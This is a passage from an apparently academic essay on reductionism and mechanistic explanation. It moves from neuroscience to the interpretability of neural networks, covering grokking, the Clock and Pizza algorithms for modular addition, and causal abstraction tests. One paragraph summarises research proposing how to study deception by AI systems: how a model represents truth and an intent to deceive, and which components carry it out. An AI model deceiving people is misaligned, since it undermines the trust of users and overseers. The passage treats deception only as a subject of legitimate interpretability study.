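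Memory supports Fodor's argument less well than money does. Before Silva's laboratory tested its mice, a team led by Pramod Dash had blocked the action of CREB-like proteins in neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*. The connections between the neurons still strengthened for a short time, but the long-term strengthening stopped. Slugs and mice have very different nervous systems, yet similar molecules help make changes last in both. Here the molecular generalisation covers more animals than one about the hippocampus could, because slugs don't have a hippocampus.

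Fodor's argument is therefore strongest for generalisations across systems that are very different inside. It doesn't show that explaining one mouse's memory requires anything above the molecular level.

### When detail makes no difference

Woodward's argument applies even to a single case. He uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red and nothing else. The pigeon sees a scarlet card and pecks. Scarlet is a shade of red, so the card's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck. But the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card, and would not have pecked at a blue one.

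"It pecked because the card was scarlet" falsely suggests that another shade of red would have had a different effect. "It pecked because the card was red" correctly separates the cards the pigeon would peck at from those it would ignore. Woodward calls the exact shade conditionally irrelevant because, once we know that the card is red, learning its shade tells us nothing more about whether the pigeon will peck.

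Povich and Craver apply the same idea to neurons. When an electrical signal reaches the end of a neuron, the neuron releases chemicals that affect its neighbours. A particular arrangement of ions and channels makes up each signal, but rearranging the ions makes no difference to the release unless it changes the voltage across the cell's membrane. If causes are things that make a difference, the signal is a cause of the release but most of the fine detail is not. This is also a reply to Kim, because a state that is sufficient for an effect may include much that is irrelevant to it.

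Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the effect being explained. If the pigeon pecked faster at scarlet than at crimson, the shade would help explain its speed. There is also a lower-level explanation of why the shade doesn't matter, involving the pigeon's eyes and brain and how training changed them. So Woodward's argument shows that the higher-level description can better explain a particular effect, but not that the higher level is independent of the lower one.

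Mechanists need a reason to leave some details out of an explanation. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, imagines a model of a neuron that describes every atom and correctly predicts when the neuron releases neurotransmitters. The model has organised parts and real causes, so it meets the basic requirements for a mechanistic explanation, but a biologist would find it far too detailed. She calls this a zooming error. She accepts that a good explanation should describe a system at the right level, but argues that mechanists have not yet given a satisfactory account of which level that is. One answer, conditional irrelevance, is to leave out any detail that doesn't affect the outcome once the rest is fixed.

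This answer also bears on the linked memories. Bickle and his co-authors imagine breeding mice without CCR5 and then artificially preventing the two groups of neurons from overlapping. Lacking CCR5 would normally help the mice link memories, but the authors presume that these mice would fail to do so. If they are right, CCR5 matters to linking largely because it affects the overlap, and once the overlap is fixed, whether the mice have CCR5 may make little further difference. The overlap is a property of groups of neurons, so an explanation that mentioned only the molecule would leave out what linking most directly depends on.

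### Causal emergence in four states

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and his colleagues tried to compare levels quantitatively. Their measure, effective information, is based on an imaginary experiment in which someone sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information is the average amount, in bits, that one learns about the next state from knowing which state was set. (One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) If a coarser description of the system has more effective information than a detailed one, Hoel calls this causal emergence.

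Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves at random to A, B or C, each with a probability of 1/3. From D, it stays in D. If an experimenter puts the system in each state a quarter of the time, each state also comes next a quarter of the time. Someone who doesn't know which state the experimenter chose then has log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of uncertainty about the next state.

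Knowing the setting removes some of this uncertainty. If the setting was D, none is left. If it was A, B or C, there are still three equally likely outcomes, which leaves log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. This happens three quarters of the time, so the average uncertainty left is ¾ × 1.585, or 1.19 bits. The effective information is therefore

2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits

Now treat A, B and C as a single state, G. The system always stays in G if it starts there, and always stays in D if it starts there. If the experimenter sets G and D half the time each, the uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit, and knowing the setting removes all of it. The effective information is

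1 − 0 = 1 bit

On Hoel's measure, the coarse description beats the detailed one, because it leaves out random movements that the experimenter can't control.

Critics object that the result depends on how often the experimenter chooses each setting. In the detailed experiment, the system starts in A, B or C three quarters of the time. In the coarse experiment, it starts in G only half the time, although G is just another name for those three states. The comparison therefore changes two things at once, the description and the mixture of settings. Keeping the mixture the same removes the difference:

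| How often the experimenter chooses each setting | Four states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D: 1/4 each (so G: 3/4, D: 1/4) | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| A, B and C: 1/6 each, D: 1/2 (so G: 1/2, D: 1/2) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the top left of the table with the bottom right. Grouping the states adds no information along either row, and a standard theorem of information theory implies that it never can if the mixture of settings stays the same.

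Hoel's defenders can reply that an experimenter using G and D would naturally choose each equally often. Hoel later connected the measure to channel capacity, the largest amount of information any mixture of settings can provide. In this example, the capacity is 1 bit for both descriptions, but only the coarse one reaches it when its settings are chosen equally often. This makes the coarse description more efficient, but it doesn't reveal a causal influence missing from the detailed one. Like shades of red, A, B and C can be swapped for one another without changing what happens next.

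*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure, Ψ. It takes the information that a property of the whole gives about its own future and subtracts the information that each part separately gives about that future. Suppose three switches flip at random, except that an even number of "up" switches always stays even and an odd number always stays odd. If we know whether the number is odd or even now, we know which it will be next, which is 1 bit of information. Knowing the position of any single switch gives no information about this, so Ψ is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A positive value counts as causal emergence.

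Ψ can also miss emergence, because it counts shared information once for each part that carries it. If the three switches always matched and never changed position, the whole would give 1 bit about its future and so would each switch, so Ψ would be 1 − 3, or −2. With many parts, this repeated counting can hide emergence. Sas and colleagues correct for it by adding back the shared information, which brings the result to zero in the switch example. They tested their correction on real and simulated flocks.

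A positive Ψ doesn't rule out a mechanistic explanation. Anyone who knows the positions of all three switches knows whether the number is odd or even. This property depends on the switches together, so it is emergent in the organisational sense, like the toothpick catapult. Sas and colleagues also caution that information measures capture statistical dependence rather than causal mechanisms.

### Parts that change their role

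What a neuron does can depend on the task. This makes it difficult to learn what each part of the brain does in isolation and then combine the results, as a reductionist might hope to do even if a mechanism's organisation matters. Michael Silberstein and his colleagues conclude that many properties of the brain are emergent and that breaking it into parts with separate functions fails to explain them. Burnston (2022), in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, agrees that context matters but rejects this conclusion.

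Burnston starts with Plinko, a game in which a ball falls through a board of pegs into one of several boxes. He imagines a lever behind the board that moves the pegs into corridors and clearings. Pulling it changes the routes the ball is likely to take, so what each peg does depends on the arrangement of the whole board. This dependence isn't mysterious, because the lever and its gears explain the new arrangement, and ordinary collisions explain each path through it.

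He thinks neuroscientists have found mechanisms in the brain that play the part of the lever. In one experiment, monkeys watched moving dots and judged whether they were moving up or down in one task, and left or right in another. A neuron that responds to motion up and to the left and one that responds to motion up and to the right support the same answer in the up-or-down task but opposite answers in the left-or-right task. Random variations in the activity of such neurons were more closely matched in the up-or-down task, which suggests that the neurons were working together. The researchers proposed that signals from areas nearer the front of the brain reorganised the neurons for each task.

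Another experiment tested which brain area makes a decision that depends on context. Mice had to remember a stimulus, compare it with another one after a delay, and lick left if the two matched or right if they didn't. Disrupting a motor area during the delay made the mice perform worse, which shouldn't have happened if a frontal area made the comparison and the motor area only carried out the response. Disrupting the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area, mattered only while the mice were taking in the first stimulus. The motor area therefore seems to help make the decision itself.

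These results don't fit the traditional reductionist plan of studying each part alone. Kaiser (2012), in *An Ontic Account of Explanatory Reduction in Biology*, lists describing parts in isolation as a feature of reductive explanation, so by her standard Burnston's examples are not straightforwardly reductive. Burnston calls them reductive because he has a weaker idea of reduction. His principle of "pragmatic downward pull" is that scientists understand a system better if they find the mechanisms at lower levels, and can't fully explain it otherwise.

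This principle requires the lower level but doesn't make the higher level dispensable. Burnston accepts that descriptions of a whole network can contribute information that descriptions of its parts don't. For example, the shape of a network may help explain why a memory survives the loss of some neurons, but he also wants researchers to find out what the particular neurons are doing. He admits that the explanations in his examples are incomplete. These explanations are good evidence that sensitivity to context doesn't rule out a mechanism, but they can't show that researchers will always find one.

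### What is left to dispute

Peter Fazekas and Gergely Kertész argued in 2011 that mechanists are committed to reduction. For a mechanism to explain what a whole does, they say, the whole must do exactly what its organised parts do together. The causal connections at the higher level are then identical to causal connections at the lower one, and mechanists need something like bridge laws to show which ones correspond. So they think mechanists can give higher levels no more independence than ordinary reductionists can.

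Povich and Craver avoid claiming identity. They point out that chess players who lose a rook mid-game can replace it with a biscuit, and it is still the same rook even though the plastic is gone. A kidney also remains the same kidney while its material changes over the years. They say instead that the organised parts "exhaustively constitute" what the whole does at a particular time. On this view a whole can outlast its parts, but at any moment the organised parts account for everything it does. Fazekas and Kertész can fairly ask how much independence that leaves the whole.

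In *Clarifying the relation between mechanistic explanations and reductionism*, Couch (2023) argues that mechanisms support a form of antireductionism. He rejects three kinds of reduction for mechanisms. The properties of a neuron are not identical to those of its ions, since no ion sends a signal down the cell. The neuron's components don't explain its behaviour without the organisation of the whole, although he thinks Bickle's view would require them to. Scientists also can't study each part of the neuron separately, because activity elsewhere in the cell affects when a channel in its membrane opens.

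Couch also thinks that scientists can derive a mechanism's behaviour without reducing it. For instance, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived the shape of a neuron's electrical signal from the laws of electrical circuits and measurements of the neuron's ions and channels. Couch would say that such a derivation needs premises about how the components are organised, and that this organisation belongs to the whole rather than to the lower level.

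A reductionist can answer that the organisation consists of facts about the components, such as where the channels are and which ions pass through them. Burnston makes a similar point about five stones in a box. Being five in number isn't a property of any one stone, but the stones and their arrangement are enough to account for it. Couch does not claim that a neuron's behaviour goes beyond the organised interactions of its parts. He and his opponents agree about what the neuron contains and how it works, so they disagree largely about whether organisation counts as part of the lower level.

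*From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes the mechanistic approach as reductionist "only to a moderate extent", because it looks inside a system for explanations but doesn't replace the whole system with general laws about its parts. Under this description, Couch and many reductionists could accept the same explanation of a neuron.

Bechtel and Burnston could still disagree about how to do research. Bechtel thinks scientists usually have to study a whole system at its own level, with tools suited to that level, while Burnston wants them to keep looking for mechanisms further down. Bickle's examples suggest that researchers need both. Silva's team had to change the CREB molecule to discover what it does for memory, but the team also needed a way to test whether a mouse remembered.

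## At what levels can a neural network be explained?

Silva's team knew which molecule it had changed in its mice, but nobody could have written down everything else that was happening in the animals' brains. Researchers who study an artificial neural network start with a complete description of it at the lowest level. They can read every weight and operation, and with enough arithmetic they can work out the network's output for any input.

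*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a single-layer Transformer that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The whole network can be written as six equations, which, given its dimensions, contain about 227,000 adjustable numbers. Anyone can put 100 and 50 into these equations and calculate a score for each of the 113 possible answers, of which 37 scores highest.

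Someone who did this for all 12,769 pairs of inputs would have a complete table of the network's answers and might recognise it as addition with remainders. But they still wouldn't know how the network gets the answers. The equations contain large grids of numbers and nothing that looks like a sum or a remainder. A full record of the calculation for one pair wouldn't show what it had in common with the calculation for the next. (Language models often pick the next token at random, but their weights still fix the probability of each token.)

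### What complete knowledge changes

Complete knowledge of a neural network removes several obstacles that biologists face. A derivation of sickle-cell disease may lack premises that biologists haven't discovered yet, but a network's output can be derived entirely from the network and its input. Experiments are also easier, because an interpretability researcher can switch a neuron off, run the same input again, and switch the neuron back on, whereas neuroscientists can't bring back neurons they have killed.

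*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi et al., 2024) agrees that networks are more accessible than brains but warns that detail alone doesn't produce explanations. Neuroscientists hoped that large projects to map the brain's connections would explain mental abilities, but one critic says these projects "overpromised and underdelivered". The paper gives two reasons: circuits in the brain rarely match mental functions one to one, and researchers who try to start from the data alone still have to choose which parts and processes to study.

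The comparison isn't quite fair, because a map of connections leaves out much of what neurons do, while a network's equations and weights describe it completely. But both reasons still apply. To get from weights to an explanation, researchers need some idea of what the network might be doing, just as physicists needed the concept of temperature to get from mechanics to the gas law. Researchers also have to decide which of the 227,000 numbers make a difference to the behaviour they want to explain. So Anderson's gap between knowing the laws and knowing what to derive from them remains.

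### Marr's levels and the parts of a network

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing any system that processes information at three levels. The computational level describes what the system does and why. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents information and which steps it follows. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the levels with a cash register. Its task is addition. It could add decimal digits from right to left, carrying where necessary, or it could add binary numbers. Gears or silicon chips can implement either algorithm. To add 89 and 12, a decimal machine first adds 9 and 2, writes 1 and carries 1, while a binary machine adds 1011001 and 0001100 to get 1100101. Both totals equal 101, so a customer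 couldn't tell from the total which algorithm the machine used.

Marr's levels are levels of description, because each describes the whole system. A network's weights, neurons, attention heads and circuits belong to levels of composition, with the whole model at the top. Marr's levels can also be applied to individual components. An attention head, for instance, has a task, a method and a set of weights that carry out the method. Researchers have to name components at the implementation level, but those components can be large or small. Some explanations of how language models retrieve facts mention only large sub-modules, not the neurons inside them.

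The parts also do not form a neat hierarchy. A circuit can combine a few neurons from one layer with an attention head from another. A feature, meaning an internal pattern, may be spread over many neurons that also take part in other patterns, so it need not be a component at any of these levels.

Vilas and colleagues use Marr's levels to criticise the common practice of locating a component that affects a behaviour and stopping before working out what the component does. By Machamer and colleagues' definition, such an explanation leaves out the component's activity. This omission can have practical consequences. Researchers located layers of a language model that carry factual information, but this didn't mean that changing those layers was an effective way to edit the facts. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits are involved in speech, but they understood the circuits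 better only after proposing the steps that speech processing requires.

He and his co-authors apply the levels to deception by AI systems. At the level of the task, researchers would ask what counts as a lie and which circumstances lead a model to lie. At the level of the algorithm, they would ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how it combines them. At the level of implementation, they would look for the components responsible. In 2024, the authors thought most research had concentrated on implementation and neglected the task. They recommend starting with the task, as someone studying bird flight should start with aerodynamics rather than feathers.

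This is good advice for studying deception, because nobody can find the mechanism of lying without first deciding what a lie is. It would have helped less with the network that adds, because Nanda's team knew the task from the start and the difficult part was finding the algorithm in the weights.

### How the network adds

Adding hours on a clock means adding with remainders, using 12 in place of 113. Each hour takes up 30° of the circle, so 10 o'clock is at 300° and five hours are 150°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, or 3 o'clock. A full turn brings the hand back to the same position, so there is no need to subtract 12.

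A network can do the same by representing each angle by its cosine and sine and using two standard identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 150° are −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives −0.43 + 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90°.

Nanda and colleagues found that their network does this on five circles at once. Each circle has a frequency k (14, 35, 41, 42 or 52), and adding 1 to a number moves it k/113 of the way around. For each possible answer c, the network computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c on each circle and adds up the five cosines. If c is correct, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so each angle is a whole number of turns and each cosine is 1.

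Here are the scores for three possible answers to 100 + 50:

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

On the first circle alone, 45 is almost as good an answer as 37. The two numbers are 8 apart, and 8 steps of 14/113 come to 112/113 of a turn, which is nearly back to the start. The other circles separate them. (The table counts all the circles equally, but in the real network the last two count about one and a half times as much as the others.)

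Particular components carry out each step. The embedding, a grid of weights that converts each number into 128 activations, supplies the cosines and sines. Two of the four attention heads compute combinations that include products of these cosines and sines, and the other two amplify the signals from the inputs. In the next layer, 433 of the 512 neurons each have activations that closely follow a formula containing products of cosines and sines at a single frequency, and for 44 of them that frequency is 14. The output weights then extract the cosine and sine of the sum on each circle from the neurons' activations and convert them into scores.

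Nanda's team tested this account with ablations, measuring the effect by the network's loss, which rises as the network gives the correct answers less probability. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The team also removed the ten patterns of neuron activity that encode the cosines and sines of the sum, two for each circle. The loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability. When the team replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the network made no additional mistakes.

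Keeping only the ten patterns and discarding all other neuron activity *halved* the loss. The tidy algorithm is therefore slightly better at the task than the network that carries it out. It also doesn't describe the network exactly, since a weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. Like Galileo's law, the description is approximate, and researchers can measure its error. Someone who wants the exact scores still has to use the weights. (Ablations are not the only check, because there are also formal tests of whether a higher-level description is true of a network.)

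The team found the algorithm using a Fourier transform, a standard method for breaking a pattern down into waves. Networks that multiply with remainders looked much messier under the same method because they seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a different algorithm that was harder to understand. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from using a version of the transform that suits addition. With the version that suits multiplication, only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns out to convert multiplication into addition.

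Remainders after division by 7 show how this conversion works. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 if we ignore multiples of 7. For example, 3² gives 2, 3³ gives 6, and 3⁵ gives 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5, and 3⁵ gives 5. This is correct because 2 × 6 is 12, which leaves a remainder of 5. Researchers could already read every weight of the networks that multiply, but they lacked the right mathematical description.

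### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that learn the same task don't necessarily learn the same algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. They use the name "Clock" for the algorithm that Nanda's team found. They argue that networks with ordinary attention tend to use the Clock because attention lets them multiply signals from the two inputs. When they fixed the attention so that every token had the same weight, the network seemed to use a different algorithm, which they call the "Pizza".

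The Pizza also places the numbers on circles, but it takes the point halfway between the two inputs instead of adding their angles. This point is inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 5 lies in the direction of 225°. Doubling this angle gives 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, or 3 o'clock, as before. A network can get the effect of doubling by using absolute values, which simple neurons can easily compute.

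The method can't determine the sum of two numbers that are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 4 should give 2 and 11 + 5 should give 4, but both pairs have the same midpoint. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle of 59, but some pairs are nearly opposite, and the network is more likely to make a mistake on these because their midpoints are so close to the centre.

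The two algorithms therefore give different scores. If w is 360° × k/59, the scores on one circle are:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues tested both formulas on the network with fixed attention, keeping only one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network answered 33% of pairs correctly with only its main circle and 91% with three circles. Each circle handles some of the pairs that the others get wrong. The complete networks were right every time, so the researchers couldn't tell from the answers alone which algorithm each network used.

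Zhong and his co-authors then varied the strength of attention and found that networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as it increased. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The team left the algorithms of the other networks for later research.

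This looks like a clear case of multiple realizability, since networks can learn at least two algorithms for the same task from the same examples. But Bechtel and Mundale's reply to Fodor also applies here, because whether two networks do the same thing in different ways may depend on how finely we describe what they do.

### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. The paper compares this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so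 on, so it must be 10, the only number on both lists.

The theorem works here because 91 is 7 × 13. 113 is prime, so it can't be split this way, but the circles do something similar. On the circle with frequency 14, the answers 29 and 45 score almost as well as 37. This circle narrows the answer down to 37 and numbers a few steps of 8 away from it. Other circles have other step sizes, and together they single out 37. McCracken and his co-authors call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. In their view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to narrow down the answer, much as two programs can run the same search but store their data differently.

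This account makes predictions that could have failed, so it is not so general that it would fit any network and explain very little. It predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, the number we divide by. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with moduli of very different sizes and found that logarithmic curves fit the results closely. They also tested a modulus of 66, which is not prime, and the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact lists like those in the theorem. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding don't follow the logarithmic rule and instead use a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus. The researchers don't know why adding layers or an embedding changes this.

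McCracken's team uses Marr's levels to explain why earlier researchers disagreed, and places its own account at the computational level. That seems wrong, because in Marr's cash register example the computational level contains only the fact that the machine adds. Narrowing down an answer with several circles is a way of adding, so it belongs at the algorithmic level. A better conclusion is that the algorithmic level contains several levels of detail. Zhong's team described what happens on one circle, and McCracken's team described the strategy of the whole network, so both could be right.

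In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that the two kinds of network differ even on a single circle. They trained hundreds of networks and examined groups of neurons that work on the same frequency. In networks with either kind of attention, the inputs to these neurons formed the flat disc that the Pizza produces, as they did in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side, produced a doughnut instead. The disc is a flattened doughnut, so they regard all these networks as one family.

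This is strong evidence that the first layers are alike, but weaker evidence that the networks are alike as a whole. Zhong's team had also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent the correct answer's score is of the distance between the inputs. Their Pizza network scored 0.17 and their Clock network 0.85. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the neurons of Clock networks also respond to this distance, which weakens the contrast, but later steps could still use the same disc in different ways. Their theorem assumes that neurons respond to each input in simple waves, so it wouldn't cover a network that adds by some other method.

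### What each level lets us predict

Someone who knows only that a network has learned to add with remainders can predict every answer it will give. This works equally well for a Clock, a Pizza or a pocket calculator, but not for a network that is still learning. Nanda's team trained their network on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but it did badly on the remaining pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose abruptly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

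Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could see that the change was less abrupt than it looked. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network's results on new pairs hardly changed. But when the researchers kept only the five frequencies in the scores, the loss was already falling during that period, so the circuit was forming long before it improved the answers. Millière and Buckner use the case to show that interpretability can help explain how networks learn as well as how they work once trained. But the researchers knew which frequencies to track only because they had studied the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

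Knowing the algorithm also helps predict where a damaged network will make mistakes. A Pizza network with one circle should fail on nearly opposite pairs, and Zhong's network did. No one would expect this pattern from the task or from a list of the important neurons.

Knowledge of an algorithm can also apply to very different systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same kind of trigonometric addition in a model that works with images of numbers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses research by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. The model uses the same decimal addition mechanism for months and weekdays, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Someone who knew only its tasks might have expected one circle of 12 for months and another of 7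 for weekdays. The paper argues that this gives us reason to expect the model to solve new kinds of addition problem correctly, as long as it keeps using the mechanism.

Other predictions depend on the implementation. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. In ordinary training, neurons with weak learning signals gradually lose their influence on the next layer. When the researchers made the signals equally strong, the effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer, calculated from the strength of their outgoing connections, rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256. Accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Both versions used the same wave-based algorithm, and the researchers' checks ruled out the Pizza algorithm.

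The networks that spread the computation over more neurons were more robust when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random. The more concentrated networks could lose more of their least useful neurons, and they learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been idle. This is multiple realizability at a lower level, since many circuits can implement the same algorithm. Which circuit a network uses affects its robustness and learning speed in ways that nobody could predict from the algorithm.

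A reductionist could object that the weights contain all this information, which is largely true for a single trained network. Anyone with the weights and enough time could delete each neuron in turn, test every pair and record the results, without using the idea of a circle. If they also knew the training method and the examples, they could predict how the network would learn subtraction by simulating the training.

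But they would have to start again for every new network. McCracken's theorem applies to networks that nobody has trained yet. Suppose we want a 90% chance that the correct answer beats every other answer by more than a tenth of the maximum score. The theorem shows that six randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, and eight for a modulus ten times as large.

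## When is a higher-level description of a network true of it?

Saying that a network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm is a claim about the steps it carries out. The claim can be wrong even if it predicts every answer correctly, because a network that had memorised the sums would give the same answers. Researchers therefore need to test a description against the network's internal activations as well as its output.

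In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation of a network. It has to be model-level, so it concerns the network itself and not the surrounding software that picks words or runs tools. It has to be ontic, so it refers only to things that exist in the network. It also has to be causal-mechanistic, tracing each step from cause to effect without gaps, and falsifiable, making predictions that could fail. The claim that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen, has causal steps but isn't ontic, because there is no aether. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to real atoms but isn't causal-mechanistic, because it leaves out the steps.

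They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. A pocket calculator would meet this standard for a network that adds. An explanation is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Causal abstraction is a way to test whether they match.

### Swapping one value

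Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model, such as a network, and a simpler one, such as an algorithm. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published a general definition in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and his colleagues developed the idea for neural networks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, restate the definition. It uses a map, τ, from the states of the network to the values of the algorithm's variables. Every state of the algorithm must correspond to at least one state of the network, and interventions must match:

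τ(I(h)) = J(τ(h))

Here h is a state of the network, I is a change to the network, and J is the matching change to the algorithm. Applying I to h and then mapping the result to the algorithm must give the same state as mapping h first and then applying J.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and someone claims that it works out x + y first. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, S. It sets S to x + y and then outputs S + z. Suppose also that a particular neuron is supposed to store S. A researcher can test this in three runs:

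1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the neuron's activation, which should be 9.
2. Run it on (1, 2, 3). The neuron should now hold 3, and the output should be 6.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite the neuron with 9 and let the network finish.

If someone sets S to 9 in the algorithm and leaves z at 3, the algorithm outputs 12. The network passes if it outputs 12 too. If the neuron has nothing to do with the answer, the network will still output 6. This is activation patching, but here the algorithm predicts the exact result of every swap, whereas in the Paris and Berlin example the researcher only checked whether one answer became more likely.

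One swap isn't enough to show that the neuron stores x + y, though. If it stores y + z, its value on (4, 5, 6) is 11, and the third run gives 1 + 11, which is also 12. Using (4, 5, 8) in the first run separates the two hypotheses, because the third run then gives 12 if the neuron stores x + y and 14 if it stores y + z.

Researchers therefore make many swaps and calculate the interchange-intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network's output equals the algorithm's. Suppose the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, and the neuron stores only x while other neurons store y and z. A swap then replaces x in the network but leaves the old y in place. In the algorithm, the swap replaces both, so the outputs match only when the two inputs have the same y. This happens in 10% of swaps, so the accuracy is 10%. If the neuron stores x + y, the accuracy is 100%.

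Even a score of 100% leaves some possibilities untested. In practice, researchers insert only values that some input produces, so they don't find out what the network would do if the neuron held another value, such as 50. They also usually compare only the final outputs.

In the strictest version of the definition, each variable has its own group of neurons and no groups overlap. Networks often spread information over neurons that are also used for other things, so Geiger's group allowed researchers to first describe a layer in new coordinates, swap one or more of those coordinates, and convert the result back into activations. Sutter and colleagues call this change of coordinates an alignment map. Researchers can find this map with distributed alignment search, in which a computer adjusts the map until the swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

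### Is the map a bridge law?

The map from activations to S is partly like the bridge law that connects a gas's temperature to the motion of its molecules. A description of the weights has no term for sums, just as mechanics has no term for temperature, so nobody can derive a claim about S from the weights without a statement that connects S to activations. That statement is also a factual claim, which a failed swap can refute.

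Causal abstraction is stricter about the map in one way than a derivation in Nagel's sense, because it requires interventions on the two levels to match, while a reliable correlation is enough for Nagel. A neuron that always equalled x + y but had no effect on the output would satisfy the correlation but fail the swap test.

The comparison fails in other ways. The bridge law for temperature holds for every thin gas, whereas a map belongs to one trained network, and retraining the network means finding a new one. Physicists can also check the bridge law independently, because they can measure temperature with a thermometer without knowing anything about molecules. Researchers have no such independent measurement of S. They know from the input what S should be, but they need the map to find it in the network. Distributed alignment search selects that map because it makes the swaps produce the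 outputs that the higher-level description predicts.

### When the map does the work

A network can score 100% for an algorithm that adds x and y first, even if the network never adds them by themselves. Suppose three neurons carry x, y and z unchanged to the last step, which adds all three. We can describe this layer with the coordinates x + y, y and z, which are 3, 2 and 3 on the input (1, 2, 3). If we replace the first coordinate with 9, as before, the neuron for x must hold 9 − 2 = 7. The network then outputs 7 + 2 + 3 = 12, which matches the algorithm's 9 + 3. Every other swap also gives a match, so the accuracy is 100%. With different coordinates, the same network also scores 100% for an algorithm that adds y and z first.

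The description is partly right, because the output depends on x and y only through their sum. In Woodward's terms, their separate values are conditionally irrelevant given that sum. The swaps confirm this, but they don't show that the network calculates x + y before it adds z.

Sutter and colleagues prove a much more general result. If researchers may use any alignment map, however complicated, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task. The assumptions are fairly weak:

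- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In each layer, some set of activations would produce any given answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the theorem holds because an unrestricted map can recover the whole input from a layer's activations and then compute whatever the algorithm needs. After a swap, it can convert the new values into activations that lead to the required answer, so the map carries out the algorithm instead of the network.

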